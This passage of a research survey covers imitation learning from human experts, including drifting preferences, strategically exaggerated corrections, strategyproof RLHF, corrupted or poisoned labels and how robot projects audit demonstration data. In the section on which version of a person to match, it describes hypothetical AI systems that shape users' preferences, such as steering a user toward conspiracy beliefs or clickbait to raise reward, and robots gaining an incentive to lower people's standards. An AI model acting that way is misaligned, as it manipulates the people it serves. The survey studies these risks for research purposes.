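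Even zero dynamic regret does not guarantee a good policy. In the earlier example by Laskey and others, a robot must choose "always left" or "always right". "Always right" is the worse policy, but it has zero dynamic regret because "always left" would do even worse in the states that "always right" visits. When λ is below 1, only one policy is best on the states it visits, so a learner cannot get stuck at a worse policy with the same property.

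The continuity condition covers changes that the learner causes by visiting different states, but it does not limit how fast the expert can change their mind. Balakrishna and colleagues extend the dynamic guarantee to experts whose behavior settles over time, with a similar continuity condition and the same extra term, 4δ Σ d_i.

When the target keeps moving, online learning results depend on the path variation V, the total distance the best answer moves from round to round. Lee and colleagues cite a bound for a learner that takes a small step after each round, which limits its total regret over N rounds to order √N(1 + V). With a single switch, V is 1, and the average regret per round goes to zero as N grows. With a switch every 50 rounds, V grows in proportion to N, so the bound on average regret grows too and is no longer useful.

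### Discounting old preferences in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they collect people's judgements over months. Often, people see two answers to a question and choose the better one. The Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a score and uses the difference in scores to calculate the probability that a person will choose one over the other. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 gives the higher-scoring answer an 88% chance. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model to reproduce people's choices, and it treats old and new choices alike.

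Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the scores change over time and discount old comparisons. They multiply the loss for a comparison from time step t by γ^(T−t−1), where T is the current time step. With γ = 0.95, a comparison from 50 steps ago counts about 8% as much as the newest.

Son and colleagues split the error into a learning term, which comes from noise and limited data, and a tracking term, which comes from out-of-date preferences. For a simple class of models with d parameters, the expected loss of reward is at most of order d√B/n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons and B limits how far the ideal parameters move in total. Halving this bound takes 16 times as much data, versus 4 times for standard methods when preferences are fixed. The best γ also depends on B, which they assume is known. If preferences keep changing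 at the same rate, B grows with time and so does the bound.

In a small artificial test, discounting and a sliding window reached similar final accuracy, but discounting needed fewer training steps. Son and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three kinds of simulated change.

In one experiment, survey opinions shifted gradually from typical American answers to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. Discounting predicted the final preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for standard methods. In another experiment, one scoring program produced the labels up to a certain date and a different one produced them afterwards. The advantage of discounting reached 20% when most labels changed and the switch came late. When no more than 70% of the labels changed, standard DPO did about as well. Telling the model the date of each comparison hardly helped.

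These experiments support discounting after a large change in a known direction, but no person changed their mind in any of them. In the third test, where the preference switched from helpful answers to safe ones, Son and colleagues also used the true date of the switch to set γ, which a developer would have to estimate from the data.

### How much people's answers really change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for real changes. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, in a new layout each time so that people would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks.

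On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often for difficult pairs. These figures include changes within a single session, so many of the changes may be slips or near-ties rather than drift. The models that Keswani and colleagues fitted to each session provide better evidence of drift. A person's models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

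Participants varied widely around the average. A neural network trained on participants' own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 least stable participants than for the 147 most stable. For three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues trained it on, its predictions for the unstable group also got worse as the number of questions since training increased.

Many of the people with stable answers relied on fewer facts in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these people may have grown tired and taken shortcuts, or may have worked out what mattered to them. A system should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. The choices alone cannot show which explanation is true, so Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons.

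Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Neither the average rating, which rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, nor the importance that researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity changed by a statistically significant amount. Individual ratings were so noisy that a person's score would have to move by about 4.4 points to show with confidence that their opinion had changed. Despite the paper's title, the results fit random variation around a stable view about as well as they fit drift.

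The same study tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted each person's change on the repeated idea, and the gain became −0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the gain was temporary. But the interval includes the original 0.29, so a lasting gain of that size remains possible. Subtracting one noisy rating per person makes a small gain hard to detect.

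Some people may have no stable preference for a learner to follow. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines two datasets of human judgements used to train language models. Excluding the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Their inconsistency therefore biased the verdicts in one direction rather than averaging out as noise, and forgetting old labels would not correct it.

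None of these people taught a robot, and their judgements were harder and more abstract than choosing a steering angle. A driver's idea of a safe turn may be steadier than a layperson's view on who should get a kidney, though a driver's preferred following distance or speed could plausibly vary more.

### When watching the learner changes the expert

*Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes "criteria drift", in which people's standards changed while they graded the output of language models. They had to grade some outputs to find out what criteria they were grading by. In DAgger, a person might similarly realize that they care about the sleeves only after seeing a robot fold a shirt badly.

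An expert's opinion can also drift without changing the labels. Some participants gave a bad grade to be consistent with their earlier grades, although they did not think the output was bad. Repeating old questions would miss this drift, because the answers would stay the same.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) examines whether such drift is genuine or a response to the examples people happened to see. Seeing concrete outputs seemed to narrow people's attention to certain criteria, and language models that wrote criteria showed a similar effect. An interactive learner constantly changes the examples the expert sees. If the policy stops dropping cups but starts moving too slowly, the expert may begin to label for speed, then go back to labeling for care when the policy drops a cup again.

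Influence can also lead the learner and the expert to settle on a behaviour between their starting points. Suppose a passenger wants the car to stay 40 metres behind the one ahead, and the car starts at 20 metres. Each round, the car closes half of the difference between its distance and the passenger's latest label, while the passenger gets used to the car and lowers the next label by a tenth of that difference. They settle on about 37 metres. The expert gives up more when the learner adapts more slowly. If the car also closes only a tenth of the difference per round, they settle on 30 metres.

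In both cases the labels converge, the disagreement goes to zero, and the theorem for converging experts applies. The learner ends up matching the expert's final view, which depends partly on where the learner started.

### Which version of the person to match

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for AI systems in general. In one example, Alice asks her assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, so the assistant can obey either her earlier instruction or her later one, but not both.

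In one model, a person's mental state determines how they score the system's actions, and those actions can change the mental state. For example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he scores at −100 at first and +100 each time once he believes them. After three steps, the total is +100. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore lead him to believe the theories whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even though he objects at the start.

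Planning less far ahead does not always stop a system from influencing its user. It rules out slow forms of influence, and it can discourage others that lower the system's reward at first. But clickbait earns reward immediately and reduces the user's trust only later, so a system that looks one step ahead will choose clickbait that a system planning further ahead might avoid.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose judgement should count.

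| Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to satisfy |
| The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection to the influence |
| The person at the start | Can lock in views the person would have outgrown |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping the person improve beyond that |
| The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often allows only doing nothing |
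| The person at each moment, looking one step ahead | Still allows quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| One version chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it |
| Every possible version, each of which must be at least as well off as without the system | May allow only doing nothing |

They conclude that a simple solution may not exist, but remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such questions.

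The choice of imitation learning method already determines which version of the expert the learner follows, usually implicitly. Balakrishna and colleagues measure success against the expert as they are at the end of training. A learner that stops querying after the first session follows the expert as they were at the start. DAgger, if it keeps all its old labels, follows an average of all versions of the expert, which in the switching example is a compromise that neither version wanted. Son and colleagues note that their method treats present preferences as correct, but that a model that stops training will later serve people according to their past preferences.

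DAgger has less incentive to influence people than the systems Carroll and colleagues worry about, because it fits existing labels and does not plan how to obtain easier ones. The passenger in the earlier example changed even though the car had no incentive to change them. If a developer then adds reinforcement learning and rewards the robot for needing fewer corrections, the robot gains an incentive to lower the person's standards, since a person with lower standards corrects less.

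If an expert has improved, the latest version is the right one to match, so the early labels should be relabelled or discounted. The latest version is usually also right when the expert's goal has changed, because a robot that follows outdated wishes is unhelpful. Alice's instruction is an exception, because she gave it to bind her later self.

A system's influence on the person's preferences is harder to handle, and asking the person again may not settle it. Carroll and colleagues point out that once a system has locked in a preference, the person may confirm it at every retraining. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument: if the only goal is to satisfy expressed preferences, a system that respects people's choices looks the same as one that gains their agreement by shaping what they want. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one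 user to a whole population, whose values also change between generations and when conditions change suddenly.

A developer can measure how much of the change in the experts' labels came from the learner. Two groups of people label the same stored states at the start and again some weeks later, and only one group supervises the learner in between. If both groups' labels change equally, the learner probably did not cause the change. If only the supervisors now accept a 30-metre gap, the developer has a reason to keep the early labels and to have someone who has not spent weeks in the car judge the distance.

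## Corrections meant to steer the learner

An expert whose goal stays the same can still give labels they would never act on. For example, someone who wants a car to keep slightly further right may give a label that would put it in the ditch, because they expect the learner to follow only part of the correction. They choose the label for its effect on the learner, but DAgger treats it as the action the expert would take.

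- Helpful teaching: the teacher wants the learner to end up with the right policy and gives whatever label will get it there.
- Saving effort: the teacher wants fewer questions. They may exaggerate one correction to avoid giving fifty more, or agree with a mediocre action so that the robot stops asking.
- Private interest: the teacher wants a policy that suits them better than it suits others, such as a shared car that drives faster than the other passengers like.
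- Sabotage: the teacher wants the learner to fail.

(An unintended overcorrection can look the same in the data.)

### A label of 2.3 metres

Suppose each label is a target position for the car, in metres to the right of the lane's centre, and the car drives at the average of all its labels. The first nine labels are 0.3, and the teacher now wants 0.5. If the teacher honestly gives 0.5 as the tenth label, the average rises only to 0.32. The teacher would have to give 2.3 to raise the average to 0.5, because the ten labels must add up to 5 and the first nine add up to 2.7.

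In general, moving the average of n labels from m to a target g takes a label of

g + n(g − m).

The more data there is, the more the teacher has to exaggerate. After 99 labels of 0.3, the teacher would have to answer 20.3 to bring the average to 0.5. Honest answers of 0.5 also move the average toward 0.5, but slowly. After nine labels of 0.3, it takes 81 honest answers to bring the average to 0.48.

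If the learner averages the labels, the label of 2.3 produces exactly the result the teacher wants. But it is the wrong action to imitate, because it puts the middle of the car outside the 3.5-metre-wide lane. The table shows where the car drives if the learner uses the same ten labels in other ways.

| How the learner uses the labels | Metres right of centre |
|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 0.50 |
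| Average that discounts old labels by 10% per round | 0.61 |
| Average of the last five | 0.70 |
| Median | 0.30 |
| Separate fit for each state | 2.30 in the tenth label's state, 0.30 elsewhere |

The last row applies if, say, the first nine labels came from a straight road and the tenth from a bend, and the learner fits the two separately. The car then leaves its lane at the bend, and the correction has no effect on the straight. A neural network falls between averaging and fitting each state separately, depending on how similarly it represents the images, so a teacher can hardly work out the right exaggeration in advance.

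Steering also makes the training loss misleading. With squared error and plain averaging, the exaggerated label of 2.3 leaves an average loss of 0.36, a hundred times the loss after an honest label of 0.5, even though the exaggerated label is the one that produces the policy the teacher wants.

Corrections can misstate what the teacher wants to some extent without doing lasting harm. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) assumes only that following each correction removes at least a share α of the gap in loss between the learner's action and the one the teacher really wants. If the policy class can also fit the corrections almost perfectly, the total regret over N rounds, measured by the teacher's real wishes, is at most of order √N/α. For example, if a car is at 0.3 and the teacher wants 0.5, any label between 0.3 and 0.7 is an improvement,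 but 2.3 is not. The tests used three programmed teachers and a simulated racing car.

### Evidence that people steer

In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) asked 21 people to help an algorithm find the highest point of a curve that only the people could see. For each point the algorithm chose, the participants reported a height, which did not have to be the true one. Their answers were off by an average of 19.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the algorithm found high points faster than it did with true answers. For example, an inflated height could send the algorithm to an unexplored part of the curve when the true height would have kept it near a lower peak.

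Participants could see the algorithm's current estimate of the curve. In a small pilot without that display, people were much worse at steering the algorithm. A DAgger expert watches the robot act but does not usually see what its network has learned, so exaggeration meant to help is more likely to go wrong.

Demonstrations also change when people mean to teach. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), online participants moved across a grid to one of three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others earned one if a partner who saw their route could then find it. The second group chose a route that distinguished the goal from its neighbours an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the first. This fits a model in which a teacher picks a route according to how strongly it would convince an observer of the true goal, even if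 a shorter one exists.

In a further experiment, some tile colours were safe and others lost the player points. People who were teaching took detours over the safe colours and went back and forth between them. Behaviour cloning would copy these detours, but inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the aims behind a person's actions, learned the values of the tiles better from them than from efficient routes.

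People who want to help a learner do not always teach it well. Sena and Howard (2019), in *Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, ran two experiments, with 30 and 36 people, and found that teachers had difficulty giving effective demonstrations. Feedback on their teaching made them about 170% to 180% more efficient than teachers without guidance.

People will even give up money to influence a learner. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or gets nothing. Participants who believed that their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers than a control group did. They did so just as often when only other people would face that AI, so private gain cannot be the whole explanation. Participants received only 5% of their earnings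 from one randomly chosen round, so rejecting an unfair offer risked at most 15 cents.

People can keep the habit after the training ends. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) found that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting more offers after hearing that their answers would no longer train anything. But knowing about the training may not be enough to start the habit. *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026) found the change only among participants who read how the AI would use their data. Those who agreed to the training without reading behaved like people who didn't know about it. Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may have cared more about fairness to begin with.

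These participants reported heights, chose routes and answered offers, but none labelled the states that a DAgger learner had reached. The results therefore make steering plausible in interactive imitation but do not measure how often it happens there or how large the exaggerations are.

### Grades that depend on the learner's policy

An experiment with a virtual dog comes closer to interactive training, although its participants graded actions instead of supplying them. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) told people to teach the dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After every step, the participant moved a slider between punishment and reward, and the software recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50.

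The dog's three runs were in fact fixed in advance. In the first two, depending on the group, it took a bad route through the green squares, an acceptable detour or the best route. In the third, it took the acceptable detour in every group. The table shows how people graded the first step of that run, which was the same step from the same square in all three groups.

| Route in the first two runs | Mean grade | Median grade |
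|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Acceptable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Best | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step if the dog had been doing worse and to punish it otherwise. This pattern could not appear if feedback depended only on the state and the action. If a learner treated each grade as a fixed fact about the step, the participants' grades would seem inconsistent, although each group's grades make sense as comments on the dog's progress.

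MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such grading is useful because a trainer can praise an imperfect action while it is an improvement and criticise it later, once the learner can do better. The trainer can also stop praising what the learner has mastered, which saves effort.

### How COACH reads a grade

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), interprets a grade as an estimate of the action's advantage,

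A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected long-run reward if the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected long-run reward if it follows that policy from s onward. The advantage is therefore positive if the action is better than what the learner usually does in that state.

Suppose three actions lead to long-run rewards of 0, 5 and 10. If the learner nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 5. Once the learner nearly always takes the best action, that advantage falls to about −5. When the learner always takes the best action, that action's advantage is zero, so the trainer can stop giving grades.

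After each grade f, COACH changes the policy's parameters by

step size × f × ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the probability of the action and ∇ gives the direction in which the parameters raise it fastest. A positive grade makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely the learner tries unlikely actions.

An older method, TAMER, treats grades as examples of a fixed reward and learns to predict them. MacGlashan and colleagues showed how this can go wrong on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then trained it to drive towards a cylinder. When it saw both, it correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. Because one reward was less than the earlier total, TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot drove off.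 Under COACH, any reward makes the robot more likely to repeat the action.

The TurtleBot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned the three simpler ones but not the two that the trainer built from parts. The trainer was one of the paper's authors and knew how the algorithm would use each grade, so the test shows what a well-informed teacher can do.

If the grades equal the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves, though a much better policy may exist. For instance, a car that has learned to pass an obstacle on a muddy left-hand track may never find the dry road on the right if every policy in between hits the obstacle more often. The policy is also optimal only for the reward implied by the trainer's grades, so if the trainer's aims are selfish, COACH will train the learner to serve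 those aims.

The grades people give may not equal the advantage. In the virtual-dog experiment, the acceptable step had an advantage of zero for a dog that always took it, but people graded that step −18.3 on average. The experiment is good evidence that grades depend on the policy, but weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that the original COACH algorithm also ignores how much the task discounts later rewards. If each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 10%, a reward of 1.5 ten steps away is worth 0.52 now. The learner should prefer an immediate reward of 1, but COACH can learn to wait. Their variant, E-COACH, adds the discount. They prove that it converges whether the trainer's grades represent immediate reward, agreement with a target policy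 or advantage, if the trainer grades consistently.

### When several people want different things

A single teacher who wants a good policy has a reason to exaggerate only because the learner does not follow corrections exactly. When there are several teachers, one can gain by misreporting even if the learner uses every answer perfectly. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem for preference feedback, where people choose the better of two outputs instead of supplying action labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) estimates a reward from these choices and trains a policy to maximise it.

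One of their examples can be adapted to two people sharing a car. Ride A is moderately fast and comfortable, and ride B is faster but uncomfortable. Ann cares only about speed and Ben only about comfort. The system picks the ride with the higher total value.

| | Ride A | Ride B |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's true value | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben's true value | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
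| Value Ann claims if she pretends to dislike comfort | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after Ann's claim | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Ann gets ride B by pretending that comfort bothers her, which raises her value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers Ben's to zero. With more people, one person who misreports strategically can do far more damage. Suppose an option gives Ann a tiny benefit, gives everyone else nothing and scores high on a feature nobody cares about, such as seat colour. If Ann claims to care enormously about seat colour, the system may choose that option over one that is excellent for everyone else. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that an existing RLHF method can lose almost all the achievable value in this way.

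A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. This protection has a price. With k people, any strategyproof method does k times worse than the best policy in some cases, even with unlimited data. The proof turns the learning problem into an election in which each possible action is a candidate. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or restrict the result to two fixed candidates. (A rule that uses chance must be a random mixture of such rules.)

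A rule that follows one voter can choose an option that is much worse for the group. Suppose ten people are choosing, and one option is worth 1 to that voter and almost nothing to the other nine. A second option is worth 0.99 to that voter and 1 to each of the others. The rule picks the first option, with a total value of about 1, over the second, with a total of 9.99. A rule that lets only two candidates win fails when everyone wants a third.

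*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, under its assumptions, RLHF approaches a strategyproof voting rule if people always choose the option they prefer. They can then lie about which option they prefer, but not about how strongly they prefer it. In ordinary RLHF, people can exaggerate the strength of a preference because they signal it through how consistently they choose.

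### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by adding assumptions, including that each person's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as speed and comfort.

1. It estimates each person's weights from that person's n comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, it takes the median weight across people. Because the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
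3. It scores every policy by its value under the least favourable of these medians.
4. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

Suppose five people's weights on speed are −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 1. The median stays at 1 if the person at 3 claims 300 or the person at −2 claims −1,000. The person at −2 could raise the median by claiming a weight above 1, but that would make the car faster, which they do not want.

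This argument requires that the system can set each feature independently. Formally, the feature values that policies can reach must form a box, or hyperrectangle. The system then provides as much of a feature as possible if its median weight is positive and as little as possible if it is negative. In Ann and Ben's rides, speed and comfort can't be set independently because more speed means less comfort. Many real tasks involve similar trade-offs.

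With exact knowledge of everyone's reported weights, honesty is always a best strategy. With limited data, estimation errors bring back some reason to lie. Someone who likes speed only a little may exaggerate so that the system does not mistake their weight for a negative one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the most that person i can gain by misreporting is of order

κ_i√(d/n).

The coverage coefficient κ_i is small if the person's comparisons are informative about every policy the system might choose. Covering only the best policy is enough for many guarantees for learning from recorded data, but not here, because a lie could lead to a policy far from the best one. For example, if someone has compared only slow rides, it is hard to estimate from their data what they would gain from a fast one.

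If everyone reports honestly, the policy's average value per person falls short of the best by at most order √(d/k) + kκ*√(d/n), where k is the number of people, n is the number of comparisons each person makes, and κ* measures how well the data cover the best policy. Adding people shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. With ten times as many people, each person has to make a hundred times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same.

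These theorems are about a fixed set of comparisons and do not apply to DAgger. A DAgger label also affects which states the learner visits next, so an early lie can change later questions, including those put to other people.

Someone who chooses which people answer which questions can steer the result even if every answer is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) simulated this in *Feedback Gerrymandering* with recorded judgements of chatbot safety. They used each person's past answers to predict which replies that person would call unsafe, then assigned people to replies accordingly while keeping everyone's workload and the gender mix for each reply the same. On one split of the data, the share of new replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe rose from 16% to 72%, though on another it rose only from 0% to 5%. In a separate test on hazards in road videos, assigning some of the questions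 by a rule that ignored past answers reduced the effect. A DAgger project with several experts would face the same risk if someone could choose who labels which states.

### Paying for honest labels

The way people are paid can change what they gain from careless or dishonest answers. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes several payment schemes, including some that work when the correct answers aren't known.

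The simplest scheme pays two people when their labels match. Suppose a careful person picks the right one of two actions 90% of the time, with independent errors, and a careless one guesses. Two careful people match 82% of the time, and a guesser matches a careful person 50% of the time. At 10 cents per match, someone paired with a careful person earns an average of 3.2 cents more per label by being careful than by guessing, which is worthwhile if they value the extra effort at less than that. But if everyone always answers "left", they match every time without looking at the road. The Bayesian truth serum is harder to game this way. It also asks people to predict how others will answer, and rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted.

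Matching payments encourage effort but may not deter someone who cares more about the final policy than about a few cents. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rules address private interest by charging each person for the loss their report causes to others. In the shared car, Ben loses 0.5 because of Ann's lie, so she would pay 0.5 for a ride worth 0.75 to her. That leaves her with 0.25, less than the 0.5 she gets by being honest. To set these charges, the system would have to express comfort and speed in money, and Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical in real applications. Hao and Duan, whom they cite, instead give more weight over time to the people whose feedback proves most accurate.

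### Deliberately corrupted labels

Saboteurs may not respond to payment at all, because they want to cause damage. Treiman and colleagues recount that in 2016 Twitter users deliberately taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist and sexist messages, and that Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Research on corrupted feedback usually ignores motive and assumes that an attacker controls at most a certain share of the data. Kleine Buening and colleagues cite methods for preference data in which the attacker can flip people's choices, and one by Mandal and others in which the attacker can also alter the recorded behaviour. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends combining people's answers with rules that are harder to manipulate than averaging, and using models that allow for real differences between people.

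The choice of rule matters a great deal for action labels, because a single label can pull an average anywhere, whereas a median stays within the range of the honest labels as long as they are the majority. They must be the majority in each kind of state, which a low overall share of corrupted labels does not guarantee. If an attacker controls 100 of 10,000 labels and spreads them evenly, honest labels remain the majority everywhere, but if those 100 are the only labels from a dangerous junction, the learner gets the junction wrong. As with any consistent mistake, the training loss may not reveal the error.

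## Auditing the labels and relying on them less

Giving early labels more weight helps when the expert tires but does harm when the expert is still learning the controls. Because the right remedy depends on why the labels are wrong, a developer needs checks that narrow down the cause. Relying on fewer labels, or using other evidence of what the robot should do, also reduces the damage from labelling errors of every kind.

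### What each check can find

Asking the expert the same question twice measures random slips without requiring known right answers. If the expert chooses between two actions and slips independently with probability η each time, the two answers differ with probability 2η(1 − η), which is 18% when η is 10%. The test measures only consistency, so an expert who was wrong 90% of the time would also give different answers 18% of the time.

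A repeat test doesn't detect errors that the expert makes every time. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and half of these errors come from states the expert always misreads. Repeated answers then differ only about 9.5% of the time, and the formula gives a noise rate of 5%, half the true error rate.

In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently operators time their takeovers. Two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at various tasks, five times each, and marked when they would step in. More than half of the takeover times differed by over a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The test shows that the timing was erratic but not whether it was late, because an operator who always reacted exactly one second too late would have appeared perfectly consistent.

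Questions with known answers expose both slips and stable errors, but only in the kinds of state they cover. If an expert always mislabels a kind of state that makes up 2% of the data, 30 randomly chosen test questions have a 55% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of including it takes about 150 questions, so it is better to pick questions from every kind of state than to pick them at random. People can also pass a few checks and still do poorly elsewhere, as some crowd workers did when labelling photographs for CIFAR-10H.

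Running the finished policy and counting its successes is the check that depends least on the labels, but it takes many runs. A developer needs about 200 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Same question twice in a session | Random slips | Stable errors |
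| Same question weeks apart | Drift, if answers differ more than within a session | Errors present from the start, and the reason for the drift |
| Same state with different learner actions | Corrections exaggerated to steer the learner | Dishonest labels that ignore the learner's action |
| Questions with known answers | Slips and stable errors | Errors in kinds of state without test questions |
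| Record of operator and time | Fatigue, and differences between people | Errors that everyone shares |
| Labels for a random sample of silent steps | Mistakes the supervisor overlooked | Mistakes the second person also overlooks |
| Success of the finished policy | Any failing that lowers success | Which labels to fix, and faults that do not affect success |

### How robot projects inspect their data

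For *RoboMIND 2.0*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) inspected about 310,000 recorded runs by two-armed robots. Operators worked in rotating shifts to limit fatigue. At the end of each day, the team checked a random sample of runs and immediately reported any problems to the operators. Quality-control staff then reviewed the remaining videos, frame by frame or in slow motion, for twelve kinds of fault and noted the time of each one they found.

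- Contact: touching other objects, bumping into things before the grasp, or moving something that should stay put.
- Handling: needing several attempts to grasp an object, or placing it badly.
- Movement: jerky motion, unnecessary detours, or excessive speed.
- Equipment: corrupted data, camera faults, or a shaking arm.
- Protocol: for example, ending the recording before the robot is back in its starting position.

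Recurring faults can point to a cause. For example, Hou and colleagues note that repeated collisions before the grasp suggest a badly aligned gripper. Because inspectors apply a common standard, they can catch faults that a repeat test would miss, such as an operator always moving too fast. They are less likely to notice when a smooth, successful movement is not what the robot's future user wants.

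The account of the inspection gives no rejection rate and no comparison of policies trained with and without inspection. Strict filtering could also discard useful recordings. If the robot misses an object and grasps it at the second attempt, the run breaks the rule against repeated grasps, but it also shows how to recover from a miss, which clean recordings don't.

Feedback after each run may prevent faults that would otherwise have to be removed later. *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (Narayanan, Shahapurkar and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Siemens for people who steer a humanoid robot through a headset. An AI model estimates task progress from camera images. Other software measures jerky movement, stalling, rapid opening and closing of the gripper, and movement close to the robot's limits. A language model turns the results into advice on what went wrong, when,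 and what to change.

In a test on 100 runs, the system flagged 24 of the 28 failures and wrongly flagged 2 successes. It took 43 seconds after each run, or about 20 if the analysis began during the run. An expert reviewer needed 15 seconds.

Three beginners then each recorded 30 runs of a task in which the robot passes an object from one hand to the other. The person who received feedback averaged 1.4 major errors per run, compared with 2.0 and 2.9 for the two who did not. Only one person received feedback, so the difference may reflect skill. The system that gave the feedback also counted the errors, so that person may have learned to satisfy its criteria without giving better demonstrations. Narayanan and colleagues leave the effect on a trained policy to future work.

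### How faulty recordings affect the policy

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) measured how detours and calibration affect trained policies. The team's collection records cover 207,030 hours, but these experiments trained each policy on only 100 demonstrations, so the size of the archive adds little to the strength of the results.

In one experiment, the team replaced some clean demonstrations of moving blocks with ones that contained pauses and detours.

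| Share with detours | Wrist path in demonstrations | Wrist path of policy | Policy's time to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.83 m | 0.94 m | 25.3 s |
| 20% | 0.88 m | 0.97 m | 28.6 s |
| 50% | 0.97 m | 1.06 m | 29.5 s |
| 80% | 1.04 m | 1.13 m | 32.6 s |

Between the first and last rows, the policy reproduced about 90% of the extra distance but only 45% of the extra jerkiness. A developer who accepts every successful demonstration would train the policy on these longer paths, so the team recommends also checking path length, smoothness and duration.

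In another experiment, the policy failed even though the operators chose correctly. The robot had to pick up a block outside its camera's view, using the nearer hand. Operators who could see the block reached for it directly. The policy trained on their demonstrations lacked the information they had used, and it chose the correct hand 50% of the time, no better than guessing. When operators first made the robot lean over and look, the resulting policy chose correctly in all 30 tests. Repeating questions or asking ones with known answers would not have exposed the problem, because the operators' choices were consistent and correct.

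Faulty data can still be useful. To imitate badly calibrated robots, the team added fixed errors to the recorded joint angles. They then tested the resulting policies on the part of a test-tube task that requires precision.

| Training data | Success in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| 100 clean demonstrations | 63.3% |
| 25 clean, 75 with errors in one direction | 66.7% |
| 100 with errors in one direction | 26.7% |
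| 100 with errors that cancel out across the data | 20.0% |

Errors that cancelled out across the data were no less harmful than errors in one direction, because each error was constant within a run. The clean quarter of the data seems to have given the policy a reference that matched the robot it would control. The study tested artificial errors on only one kind of policy model, so 25% is not a general rule.

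### When recorded runs are enough

People are often more accurate when they steer than when they label a run they do not control. Recordings of people steering would therefore be preferable to interactive labels if the learner learned as much from them.

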